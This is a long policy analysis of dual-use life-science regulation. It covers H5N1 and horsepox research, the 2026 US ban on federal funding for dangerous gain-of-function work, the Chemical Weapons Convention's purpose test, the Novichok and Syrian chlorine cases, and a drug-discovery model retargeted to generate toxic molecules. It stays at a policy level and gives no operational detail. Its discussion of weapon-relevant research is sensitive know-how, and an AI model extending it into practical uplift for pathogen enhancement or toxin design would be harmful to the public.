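Supporters of the H5N1 experiments say the results showed health officials which mutations to look for. If a wild virus acquires one, countries can watch it more closely and choose better strains for vaccine stockpiles. The WHO participants expected the results to make surveillance more sensitive and thought the findings might help with vaccines. A majority of the NSABB agreed in March 2012, partly because of new data on how the virus was changing in the field, but acknowledged that scientists still had to validate these ideas. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), which reviewed the literature, credits such work with advancing science.

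The six dissenters on the board doubted the practical value. They argued that wild viruses might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, and that watching for the published mutations could distract from more important ones. They also pointed out that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. The experiments give the first point some support, because the two groups found different sets of mutations that let H5N1 spread between ferrets, and there are probably other sets that nobody has found. A partial list of warning signs can still be useful, but only if laboratories sequence enough wild viruses to notice them.

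The horsepox case also raises the question of whether researchers could have got the same benefit more safely. Evans said his techniques would help to turn poxviruses into new vaccines and treatments for diseases such as cancer. He told Michigan Public (2018) that it made little sense to put one virus off limits when biologists everywhere used the same technology. Inglesby replied that nobody seemed willing to pay for the years of work a new smallpox vaccine would need. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already had a strain of horsepox and would have shared it, but Evans said he had made his own inquiries and concluded that it was unsuitable. If he was wrong, the synthesis added risk for almost no medical gain.

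HHS reviewers considered safer alternatives to the two projects that NIH funded in 2019, and found no feasible ones that would have answered the same question as well. Outsiders can't easily check that finding. In 2026, GAO was still asking the department to publish more about how it assesses risks.

The critics have the better case on horsepox, because a safer source of the virus may have existed and testing a vaccine did not require the detailed instructions. The H5N1 papers are harder to judge. Their main finding, that the virus could adapt to spread between mammals, was important, and studying a harmless relative could not have shown it. The benefit of publishing the exact mutations is less certain, and nobody has measured how much publishing them has improved surveillance or would help an attacker.

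### The wider scope of the 2024 policy

In early 2023 the NSABB concluded that the DURC policies were too narrow and that the 2017 framework gave researchers and their institutions too small a role, according to Ripon Advance's *McMorris Rodgers*. The White House science office responded in May 2024 with a single policy to replace those of 2012, 2014 and 2017. It extended review from the 15 agents to all the pathogens and toxins in the Select Agent Program, and to other pathogens that laboratories handle under high containment. It also made researchers responsible for identifying work that might produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Their institutions then checked that assessment before the funding agency did.

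The wider list would have covered more of the dangerous work, but also much more of the harmless work. It still depended on federal money, so another privately funded project in Canada would have escaped it. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but the government soon abandoned it and in July 2026 banned federal funding for a category it called dangerous gain-of-function research.

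## The 2026 US ban on dangerous gain-of-function research

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy and, until they had done so, to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (DGOF research). An NIH notice reproduced by the University of Maine defines this as research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible.

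In its *Implementation Update*, issued two days after the order, NIH stopped accepting applications for such research and withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy. In June it gave its grant holders until the end of the month to look for DGOF research among their projects. The Department of Agriculture issued separate guidance to agricultural researchers, according to Kuiken (2025) of the Congressional Research Service.

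The order allowed 120 days for a replacement policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, but that deadline passed in early September 2025 without one. Reason (2025) reported that opponents of gain-of-function research worried the government would never impose meaningful limits, and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026 and came out on 28 July.

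The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research but does not make the research illegal. According to its first footnote, stopping all such work in the United States would require further legislation, and a group of officials will explore rules for privately funded research.

### Seven outcomes and no list of agents

The 2026 policy drops the 2012 policy's list of 15 agents but keeps seven outcomes that closely resemble its seven effects:

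1. making the agent more harmful;
2. weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making it resist useful drugs or other treatments, or making it harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent.

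In 2012, a matching project only went to a committee. Now a project cannot receive federal money if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

The policy now excludes very few agents by type. It uses a criminal statute's definition of an agent, which covers any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, or damage equipment, and so would include bread mould.

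The seven outcomes also describe a lot of ordinary research. Virologists often adapt a virus to infect laboratory mice so that they can test vaccines on the mice, and this changes which species the virus infects. Biologists who turn poxviruses into cancer treatments want the viruses to infect tumours, so they may change which tissues the viruses infect. The ban therefore has to rely mostly on the condition about consequences to separate dangerous projects from harmless ones.

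The policy defines these consequences as an event with substantially negative effects on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include an outbreak that hospitalizes so many people that the health system cannot function properly, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. But defining "significant" as "substantially negative" is close to circular, and "could" sets no minimum probability. The definition also includes information hazards, so officials can treat a project as dangerous because of what people could learn from its results, even if the organism never leaves the laboratory.

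This test covers work that the old list missed. The mousepox study would match the second outcome, and the horsepox study would probably match the seventh. Officials could also treat the horsepox paper as an information hazard. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for a group that campaigns for stricter rules, Wain-Hobson writes that the ban also covers the revival of the 1918 influenza virus and experiments like the two on H5N1.

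However, the policy would not have stopped the horsepox project, which was Canadian and privately funded. Institutions that receive federal money for life-science research must now look for DGOF research that other funders pay for and report it every year. Those without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, though not doing so may count against them if they later apply for federal funding.

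### "Potential" DGOF research

The same seven outcomes define a second category, "potential DGOF research". It covers work that "could potentially result" in one of them and could have significant negative consequences. An agency may fund this research after an independent board has reviewed it to make sure it isn't DGOF research. Because both categories use the same outcomes, whether a project is banned depends on how likely experts think an outcome is and how bad they think its consequences could be.

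The policy does not define a "substantial risk". It does explain when research "has the potential" for an outcome, which is when experts in the field would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". If this explanation also applies to the definition of potential DGOF research, as seems likely, projects that could have serious consequences fall into three groups:

| Experts' view of a listed outcome | Category | Federal funding |
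|---|---|---|
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | Neither | Allowed in the usual way |
| A non-trivial chance | Potential DGOF research | Allowed after independent review |
| A substantial risk, or the researchers seek it or have achieved it | DGOF research | Prohibited |

The middle group fixes the main weakness of the 2017 test, "reasonably anticipated", because uncertainty is now itself a reason for review.

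But a project's category may depend on how much work experts consider at once. Suppose an experiment has a 1% chance of producing a listed outcome. Experts might call that highly unlikely and put the experiment in neither category. A grant that pays for 100 such experiments has about a 63% chance of producing the outcome at least once, if the experiments are independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), and most people would call that substantial. The policy's definitions apply to "research", while its explanation of likelihood refers to "experiments", so either calculation seems defensible.

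Some people who wanted a complete ban see the second category as a loophole. In *New Trump Admin Policy Permits Gain-of-Function Experiment Funding Under New Definition*, a post in a partisan newsletter, Fleetwood argues that taxpayers will continue to fund experiments that make pathogens more harmful. The policy's text only partly supports this, because researchers in that category must alter their experiments so that they do no DGOF research. Still, a lenient board could approve projects that a strict one would consider banned, and the definitions don't settle which board is right.

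### How benefits count

The policy justifies the ban by citing "clear cases" in which the potential benefits do not outweigh the risks, and says that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance". But a footnote to the definition of DGOF research states that some research will help develop medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. Since the footnote belongs to the definition, the weighing seems to help decide whether a project is DGOF research. A project with a substantial risk of a listed outcome might then escape the ban if its medical value were high enough.

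The policy also does not prohibit the development of "essential medical products" or of countermeasures against bioterrorism and biological weapons. A vaccine developer might claim that this exempts the whole project, including a step that makes a virus more harmful. An official could reply that the developer may make the vaccine but not take that step. Both readings are possible because the policy doesn't define "essential" or specify how much medical value would justify a given risk.

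The only benefit the footnote mentions is countermeasures. On a strict reading, the better surveillance that supporters of the H5N1 experiments hoped for wouldn't count, and neither would research that explains how a disease works but is many years from a treatment.

Agency heads can request a faster review, within 30 days, if the benefits exceed the risks and the work either responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. Even in these cases, the policy does not state that the board may approve DGOF research.

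The rules on foreign research require much less judgement. The federal government may not fund life-science research in a "country of concern", however harmless the project, or research outside the United States by a listed institution or person. Elsewhere, agencies must first assess any research that could pose a threat in a country with inadequate oversight. Once the government publishes its lists, officials can apply the first rule by checking names and addresses. But a project's location is a poor guide to its danger, so the rule will also exclude harmless collaborations.

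### Mirror organisms and computer designs

Another footnote, which Wain-Hobson calls excellent, adds the creation of mirror organisms to the first of the seven outcomes. Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and known life consistently builds its proteins from one form. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but scientists warned in *Science* in 2024 that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria.

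The footnote on mirror organisms is probably the easiest part of the ban to apply. Reviewers can see whether a project aims to create one, and no industry or medical treatment depends on them. The footnote does not cover mirror-image molecules, which chemists already make, partly because the body breaks them down slowly and this can be useful in a drug. Banning a technique before anyone uses it blocks much less useful work than banning one that laboratories rely on. It is harder to decide how early to stop research, because researchers could make many components of a mirror cell before creating an organism.

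The policy is far more permissive about purely computational research. It doesn't prohibit such research, even to design "novel forms of biological agents", unless a listed foreign country, institution or person is involved. The usual rules apply if a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. The White House science office will convene officials to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous biological projects.

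The exemption is defensible because it protects much useful modelling and because a design cannot infect anyone until someone with the right materials and skill builds it. But a design is easy to copy, and someone could build it in a laboratory that receives no US money. The exemption also fits badly with the policy's definition of harm, which includes information hazards, because a federally funded researcher could publish a dangerous design that no agency would pay anyone to make.

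Controls on genetic material would catch some of these designs. NIH announced in November 2026 that its grant holders must buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. The deadline is July 2027, or October for machines that make the material in the laboratory, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes. This rule too applies only to people who receive federal money. Controls on the biological data used to train AI models would act before anyone had a design.

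### A tuberculosis project under the rules

In a hypothetical example of the procedure, a microbiologist at an American university wants NIH to fund a study of how tuberculosis bacteria survive a new antibiotic. She doesn't want to make a more dangerous strain, but some of the bacteria might become resistant during the work, which is the third outcome on the list.

Before applying, a researcher must decide whether her project is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, potential DGOF research or neither, and attest to her answer in writing. If she thinks it may be DGOF or potential DGOF research, she must analyse its risks and benefits with a university committee of at least five experts who have no conflict of interest. A designated university official then certifies the application.

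If NIH is considering funding the project, the researcher and the committee must write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must change the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place, for example by using a weakened strain. It must also include safeguards, such as better cybersecurity, limits on who can enter the laboratory and controls on how the researcher shares information.

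These controls may give officials influence over publication that they lacked in the H5N1 dispute, because a researcher who accepts limits on sharing as a condition of her grant agrees to them before she has results. The policy does not explain how such limits fit with NSDD-189, under which research is either classified or open.

NIH sends the documents to the independent board, whose members must have expertise in fields such as microbiology, ethics and law enforcement. The board should make a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", and NIH then decides whether to fund the project. If it does, the university committee must check at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

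If the work later appears to meet the definition of DGOF research, she must stop at once and notify the university and NIH within 24 hours. A single unexpected result can therefore turn a project the board has approved into a prohibited one. If she fails to recognise and report such a result, she and the university may lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

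Universities must also accept that complying with the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. Mondaq's legal analysis, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, warns that this could expose them to liability under the False Claims Act. That law lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly obtains federal money with a false claim.

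The researcher could instead attest that her project falls into neither category. NIH would check her answer and could disagree, and the board may audit up to 25% of such attestations each year. This clearly improves on the 2017 framework, which left the decision to the funding agency.

The penalties give a researcher a strong reason to seek review even if she thinks her project is harmless. Suppose a review would delay her by three months, while wrongly denying the risk would lose her five years of funding. If she weighs only the delay against the lost funding, she should ask for a review whenever she sees more than a 5% chance that officials will later disagree with her, because three months is 5% of five years. In practice she would also consider the chance that the board rejects the project, and officials may rarely impose the full penalty. Some researchers will avoid the problem by choosing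 another subject. Nobody can count the projects they never proposed, so official figures on reviews and refusals will understate how much research the policy prevents.

### The suspended projects

The best evidence of overreach comes from NIH's suspensions under the executive order in 2025. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, reported that NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research. In a letter, Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, flagged 172 more for possible suspension.

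Officials had flagged 12 of the tuberculosis awards under the part of the order that covers drug resistance and evading detection. According to the group, most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, persist despite treatment or evade the immune system. The bacterium already does these things in patients, and some of the projects explicitly aimed to weaken it. Tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year, so even a modest delay to a successful treatment could lead to many more deaths, though nobody can say whether any of these projects would have led to such a treatment.

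NIH staff disagreed about which projects belonged on the list. Employees at its institute for infectious diseases identified projects that could meet the definition, then removed those they judged did not meet it. Memoli told them to submit the full list. In a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate because the order left the final determination to a later process. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli's decision added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe.

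If the *Post* is right, NIH's own reviewers had cleared about a quarter of the suspended awards, though they could have been wrong. NIH also released 10 of 21 projects from the 2014 pause. A rule based on these outcomes therefore seems to stop a good deal of research that experts consider acceptable.

NIH had a reasonable argument for a brief pause, since Memoli's instruction removed the discretion that had weakened the 2017 framework. The argument weakens the longer the pause lasts, because staff had already judged these projects and nobody has replaced their judgement with a better one.

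The American Society for Microbiology also objected, on behalf of 40 organisations. In *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* (2025), it told NIH's director that the suspensions hampered the development of treatments and diagnostic tests. These organisations have an interest in research funding, but they were describing grants that NIH had already stopped, so they did not have to guess how officials would interpret the rules.

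### Support and criticism

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented the 2026 policy as the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives and national security. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) also emphasised independent review and stronger enforcement. Wain-Hobson thinks uncertain projects should be reviewed case by case, because no list can anticipate everything life-science research will produce. The history of the earlier policies supports both views.

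Critics mostly object to the ban's breadth and uncertainty. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safe laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease. Better laboratories would reduce the chance of accidents, but they wouldn't help if the main danger is that someone else could use the published results. Infectious disease experts warn in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks.

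*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, who believes the government intends to discourage infectious disease research of all kinds. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford, told Reardon that the 2026 policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how agencies apply it. Lipsitch is harder to dismiss as a defender of the field because he has long argued for stricter controls and, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, cautiously supported the 2025 order.

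Under the same definition, a strict official could treat most research on drug resistance as dangerous gain-of-function research, while a lenient one could approve an experiment much like those on H5N1 by giving enough weight to a possible vaccine.

### RAND's proposal and the missing guidance

RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (working paper, September 2026) recommends that agencies adopt an objective, transparent framework with defined criteria for DGOF research. It suggests the criteria could help both human experts and AI systems review projects.

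Defined criteria would help researchers predict decisions and make it easier to notice when two agencies treat similar projects differently. They might also settle whether a 1% risk counts per experiment or per grant. But some disagreements would remain, because somebody would still have to estimate what a paper would enable its readers to do, the question that divided the NSABB over Fouchier's paper. More precise criteria would also have some of the problems of a list, since researchers could design projects to score just under the limit. And publishing a detailed scale of which changes make a pathogen most dangerous could itself be an information hazard.

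The agencies' guidance could supply criteria of this kind. Counting from 20 July 2026, the policy sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | Date | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 18 October 2026 | The independent review board |
| 120 days | 17 November 2026 | Agencies' guidance for institutions, and the list of foreign entities of concern |
| 180 days | 16 January 2027 | University review committees and official contacts, and new terms in research awards |

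The policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days for the guidance, but a later section gives them 120 days. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline.

NIH does not appear to have met it. In late November 2026, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes and advised its researchers to keep watching for guidance. The list already included NIH's 13 November instructions on screening genetic material.

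The delay prolongs the executive order's suspension, which stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review process. Until then, NIH is keeping every project it flagged as potential DGOF research on hold. The temporary rule is therefore stricter than the permanent one, which would allow many of these projects after review. By November 2026, any tuberculosis project that NIH had suspended in July 2025 and not released had been on hold for about 16 months.

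The board may then need much longer to deal with them all. The suspended awards and the 172 others that Memoli flagged come to at least 212. If all needed review, the board would have to complete about four reviews a week to finish within a year, compared with about one a year under the 2017 framework. Many of the 212 may need no review, but the board will also receive new proposals from every federal agency that funds life-science research.

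## Chemical weapons and the ban on purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention bases its ban on what a chemical is intended for, whereas the US policy on dangerous pathogen research is based on what an experiment might produce. The convention opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements it. Members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

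The ban on chemical weapons is the strongest example of a ban that works even though useful and harmful methods overlap. States gave up a class of weapons without giving up the chemistry behind them, which also produces plastics, pesticides and medicines. The treaty was only part of the reason. Many armies had already decided that gas was of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits, so they gave up much less by renouncing it than they would have by renouncing nuclear weapons.

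### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". A precursor is a chemical used to make a toxic one. The exception applies only if the "types and quantities" of the chemicals are consistent with the permitted purpose. This rule is known as the general purpose criterion.

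The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine. States may also hold toxic chemicals for developing protection against them, for law enforcement, and for military uses that don't depend on their toxicity. A chemical counts as toxic if its action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, regardless of its origin or how it is made. The ban therefore covers natural poisons and chemicals not yet invented.

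Chlorine shows why the negotiators needed such a rule. Water companies disinfect drinking water with it, and manufacturers use it to make PVC. It was also one of the first chemical weapons of the First World War. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, recall that Fritz Haber, whose synthesis of ammonia is still essential to fertiliser production, was a key figure in turning chlorine and phosgene into weapons. Thiodiglycol, a less familiar example, is used in inks and dyes but is also a precursor of mustard gas. Banning either substance would stop a great deal of harmless work. The purpose test allows an ink maker to hold thiodiglycol while prohibiting an army from holding it to make mustard gas.

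Inspectors can check the types and quantities of chemicals at a site, even though they cannot observe what the chemicals are intended for. If an ink factory buys ten times as much thiodiglycol as it needs for the ink it sells, its owner has to account for the excess, whatever he says about his intentions. Nuclear inspectors similarly rely on material they can measure.

### What the schedules do

The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine how closely the OPCW watches each chemical. A fourth group covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals.

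| Group | Example | Limits and declarations | Routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | At most 1 tonne per country, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes; annual declarations | Declared production facilities |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Annual declarations above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Sites above ten times the declaration threshold |
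| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Annual declarations above 30 tonnes | Sites above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Declarations above 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some chemicals | Sites above 200 tonnes |

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sorts chemicals by danger and commercial use. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no permitted use, Schedule 2 chemicals are not produced in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 chemicals may be. The annex states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Inspectors use them to decide where to look, while legality depends on the purpose test.

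Chlorine is on none of the schedules. It seems to meet the criteria for Schedule 3, since armies have used it and industry makes it in bulk, but the criteria are only factors for states to consider. It also isn't an organic chemical, so states don't have to declare the plants that make it. Using chlorine as a weapon is still as illegal as using sarin. Leaving a chemical off the schedules therefore weakens monitoring but not the ban, whereas leaving horsepox off the US list of pathogens put it outside the policy altogether.

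The schedules have sometimes obstructed harmless work. Saxitoxin, a poison that accumulates in shellfish, is in Schedule 1, but laboratories need tiny amounts of it for diagnostic tests. Members originally had to give 30 days' notice before sending any to another country. In 1999 they removed the waiting period for medical and diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams. Similarly, under Article II, a plant that unavoidably makes a highly restricted chemical as a by-product does not count as a weapons facility if the by-product is at most 3% of its output and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection.

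Such narrow exceptions are easier to write when the rule concerns quantities. Five milligrams of saxitoxin is the same amount in every laboratory, but laboratories can interpret the phrase "substantial risk" in the US policy on pathogens differently.

### What inspectors depend on

The system relies heavily on governments and companies to report honestly. Companies tell their governments what they make, use, import and export, and the governments pass declarations to the OPCW. Most declared industrial sites can be inspected. According to UK government guidance (2016), an inspection essentially checks whether a site's declaration is accurate and its activities are consistent with the treaty. Routine inspectors have no reason to visit a secret laboratory, because it is not declared.

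The treaty's remedy for this is the "challenge inspection": any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice. No member appears to have ever used it, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing and might invite an accusation in return.

Quantities are also less informative for common chemicals. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released more than 150 tonnes of chlorine. The world now makes tens of millions of tonnes a year, so the same amount would be a few millionths of annual production, too small a loss for any accounting system to detect. The quantity test works much better for Schedule 1 chemicals, since even a small unexplained stock is suspicious.

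Chemical industry associations supported the treaty and advised negotiators on how inspectors could visit factories without exposing trade secrets. Since 2000, the treaty has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, which gives any country with a chemical industry a commercial reason to join. The treaty also encourages free trade in chemicals for permitted purposes and open exchange of scientific information about them, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) notes. Members therefore accept factory inspections in exchange for market access, an arrangement that the rules on pathogen research lack.

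### The Novichok agents

Soviet chemists began secretly developing the nerve agents now known as Novichoks in the 1970s. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not list them in March 2018, when attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A woman who came into contact with the poison later died. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied responsibility.

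The poison was already illegal in 2018, because the treaty doesn't permit murder as a purpose. In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add the Novichoks to Schedule 1. The change took effect in June 2020 and made them subject to the limits and declarations in the table above. Before then, a government could have kept an undeclared stock and called it protective research.

After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, the OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed ones but was not itself on the schedules. A ban based only on a list would have been out of date within three months of the list's revision, but the purpose test already covered the new agent.

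Listing a chemical can also be an information hazard, because the entry has to identify what it covers. A purpose test lets a state ban a poison without describing it publicly. But keeping such chemicals obscure makes them harder to defend against. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of its scientific advisers, notes that little public information is still available about the four entries added in 2020, and that the organisation needs this information to choose detectors and protective equipment.

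The Novichok attacks are much worse evidence that the treaty can prevent use. In September 2017, less than six months before the Salisbury attack, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Inspectors could verify the destruction of what Russia declared, but a few grams kept elsewhere would have been almost impossible to find.

### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up its declared stockpile under international supervision. Chlorine attacks followed. Syria could not surrender all its chlorine because it needed some to treat water.

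Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW concluded in 2016 that Syrian government forces had used chlorine against several towns. Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate in 2017, so in 2018 the treaty's members voted to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible. Its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for further chlorine attacks, including one on Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, a penalty they had never imposed before.

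These attacks were easy to classify under the purpose test, because dropping cylinders of chlorine from a helicopter is clearly not a way to purify water. But the evidence of purpose appeared only when people were already dying. For a common chemical, the treaty therefore works mainly like a criminal law, which condemns the act afterwards and deters it only as far as the offender fears the consequences. Syria's government had little to fear because it had a protector on the Security Council.

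### Gas for police use

Tear gas is the clearest example of a chemical regulated by purpose alone. The treaty lets police use it on rioters but forbids its use as a method of warfare. The treaty defines such riot control agents as unlisted chemicals that quickly cause irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends.

The exception for law enforcement covers more than riot control, and states disagreed for years about how much more. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol containing derivatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants held more than 800 hostages. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the aerosol. Under one reading of the treaty, this use was allowed because ending a siege is law enforcement. Critics replied that, read this way, the exception would let governments develop and stockpile weapons.

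*The risk of developing more potent fentanyl analogs*, a review of the medical and policy literature, points out that such drugs don't fit the definition of riot control agents, because they can kill at doses that forces might use, and that the treaty has no category for "non-lethal" chemical weapons. In December 2021, members voted 85 to 10, with Russia opposed, for an understanding that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement.

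It took nineteen years after the siege to settle this one point, and the minority still disagrees. Banning purposes instead of techniques moves the dispute from chemistry to which purposes to allow, and a vaguely defined purpose can be as hard to apply as a vaguely defined technique. The dispute did limited damage because it concerned one class of drugs and one kind of user, and manufacturers could keep making anaesthetics while diplomats debated it.

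### The treaty on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has a very similar test. Brackmann and colleagues explain that it bans biological agents and toxins unless a peaceful aim, such as preventing disease or protecting people from attack, justifies the type and amount. But the convention has no verification system and no body like the OPCW. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, employing tens of thousands of people. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

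Negotiators worked on a verification system for the biological weapons treaty in the 1990s, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. The treaty also lacks a permanent process for reviewing new science, while the chemical weapons treaty has required a scientific advisory body since it was written. In 2024 the IAP, a network of science academies, hosted a trial meeting for a possible advisory body for the biological treaty, with 38 experts from 32 countries.

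The contrast suggests that a purpose test needs someone to check it, though it does not show that inspectors would have caught the Soviet Union. Biology is harder to inspect because microbes reproduce. Making tonnes of nerve agent takes tonnes of precursors, but a laboratory can grow a large amount of bacteria from a sample too small to see. Inspectors can therefore infer much less about a laboratory's purpose from the quantity it holds on the day they visit. The equipment for making vaccines is also often suitable for making weapons.

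### A drug-discovery model with its goal reversed

Work done on a computer involves no quantity of chemicals at all. In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to a conference to discuss how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company had a model that proposed new molecules, rewarding predicted usefulness as drugs and penalising predicted toxicity. For the conference, the researchers made it reward predicted toxicity instead.

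Fabio Urbina and three co-authors published the result in 2022. In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold (paper's first page, reproduced in a later presentation by co-author Ekins, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*). These included known chemical warfare agents and many new molecules that the model predicted to be more toxic. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina says the exercise "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

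The researchers withheld the details of their approach. Ekins recalls that Spiez Laboratory approved the paper before they submitted it, and that the editor and reviewers cut more details. Publication led to invitations from governments and the OPCW, but he still wonders whether the paper should have been published. It may have given the idea to people who had never thought of it, as an earlier invitation had done for the researchers themselves.

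Nobody made or tested any of the 40,000 molecules, and a prediction of toxicity can be wrong. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, says the experiment demonstrated how easily someone can redirect such a model, not how poisonous the molecules are. Brackmann and colleagues, from Spiez Laboratory and ETH Zurich, add that a weapon made from a new molecule would still be illegal, and that anyone wanting a chemical weapon would find the established agents easier to produce.

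They are right about the law, but the treaty's method of checking purposes is of little use here. The ban on developing chemical weapons probably covers a government that runs such a model to find one. The company's run was probably legal because its purpose was protective. Both runs would use the same program and computer and produce the same file of results. An inspector who found the file could not check whether the quantity was excessive, because a list of molecules has no quantity in the treaty's sense.

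A purpose test can still apply later, when someone tries to make a predicted substance. That person needs precursors, equipment and a place to work, all of which are subject to the treaty's existing controls. This is a good reason not to ban drug-discovery software, since a ban would stop useful research at the step where misuse does the least direct harm. The controls are less reassuring if the designer can get someone else to do the physical work.

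### The OPCW's work on AI

The advisers' 2026 report discusses this possibility. Making chemical weapons has always required tacit knowledge, precursors and special equipment. Software can now suggest how to make a molecule, and "cloud laboratories" let customers send instructions over the internet to robots that carry out experiments. The report cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations offering such services. Customers may never buy or handle the chemicals themselves, so monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment would miss some of this activity.

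The OPCW's advisers acknowledge that it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. They recommend keeping a list of companies that sell software for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to products that anyone can use without an identity check. They also discuss having suppliers screen requests for prohibited chemicals, test models for dangerous abilities before release, and verify customers' identities and purposes, in effect taking over the inspector's job of judging purposes.

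That could work for a cloud laboratory, which has to receive an order and handle the materials, but not for a program that people download and run on their own computers, because no supplier sees their queries. The advisers' proposed warning signs include unusual patterns of queries and rapid work on new precursors, but a chemist looking for a new pesticide may do both. Another sign is the acquisition of toxic chemicals "without legitimate context", but to judge that, an investigator still has to determine what the person intends.

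The advisers also want the OPCW to use AI defensively. Thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons may be as lethal but fall outside current controls. The report recommends that the organisation explore tools to map them, predict their properties and find production routes that avoid scheduled precursors. Inspectors could then prepare detectors and fill gaps in the schedules before an attacker exploits them. This work would repeat much of what Urbina's team did, but on a larger scale and for a permitted purpose, and the resulting map would itself be highly dangerous.

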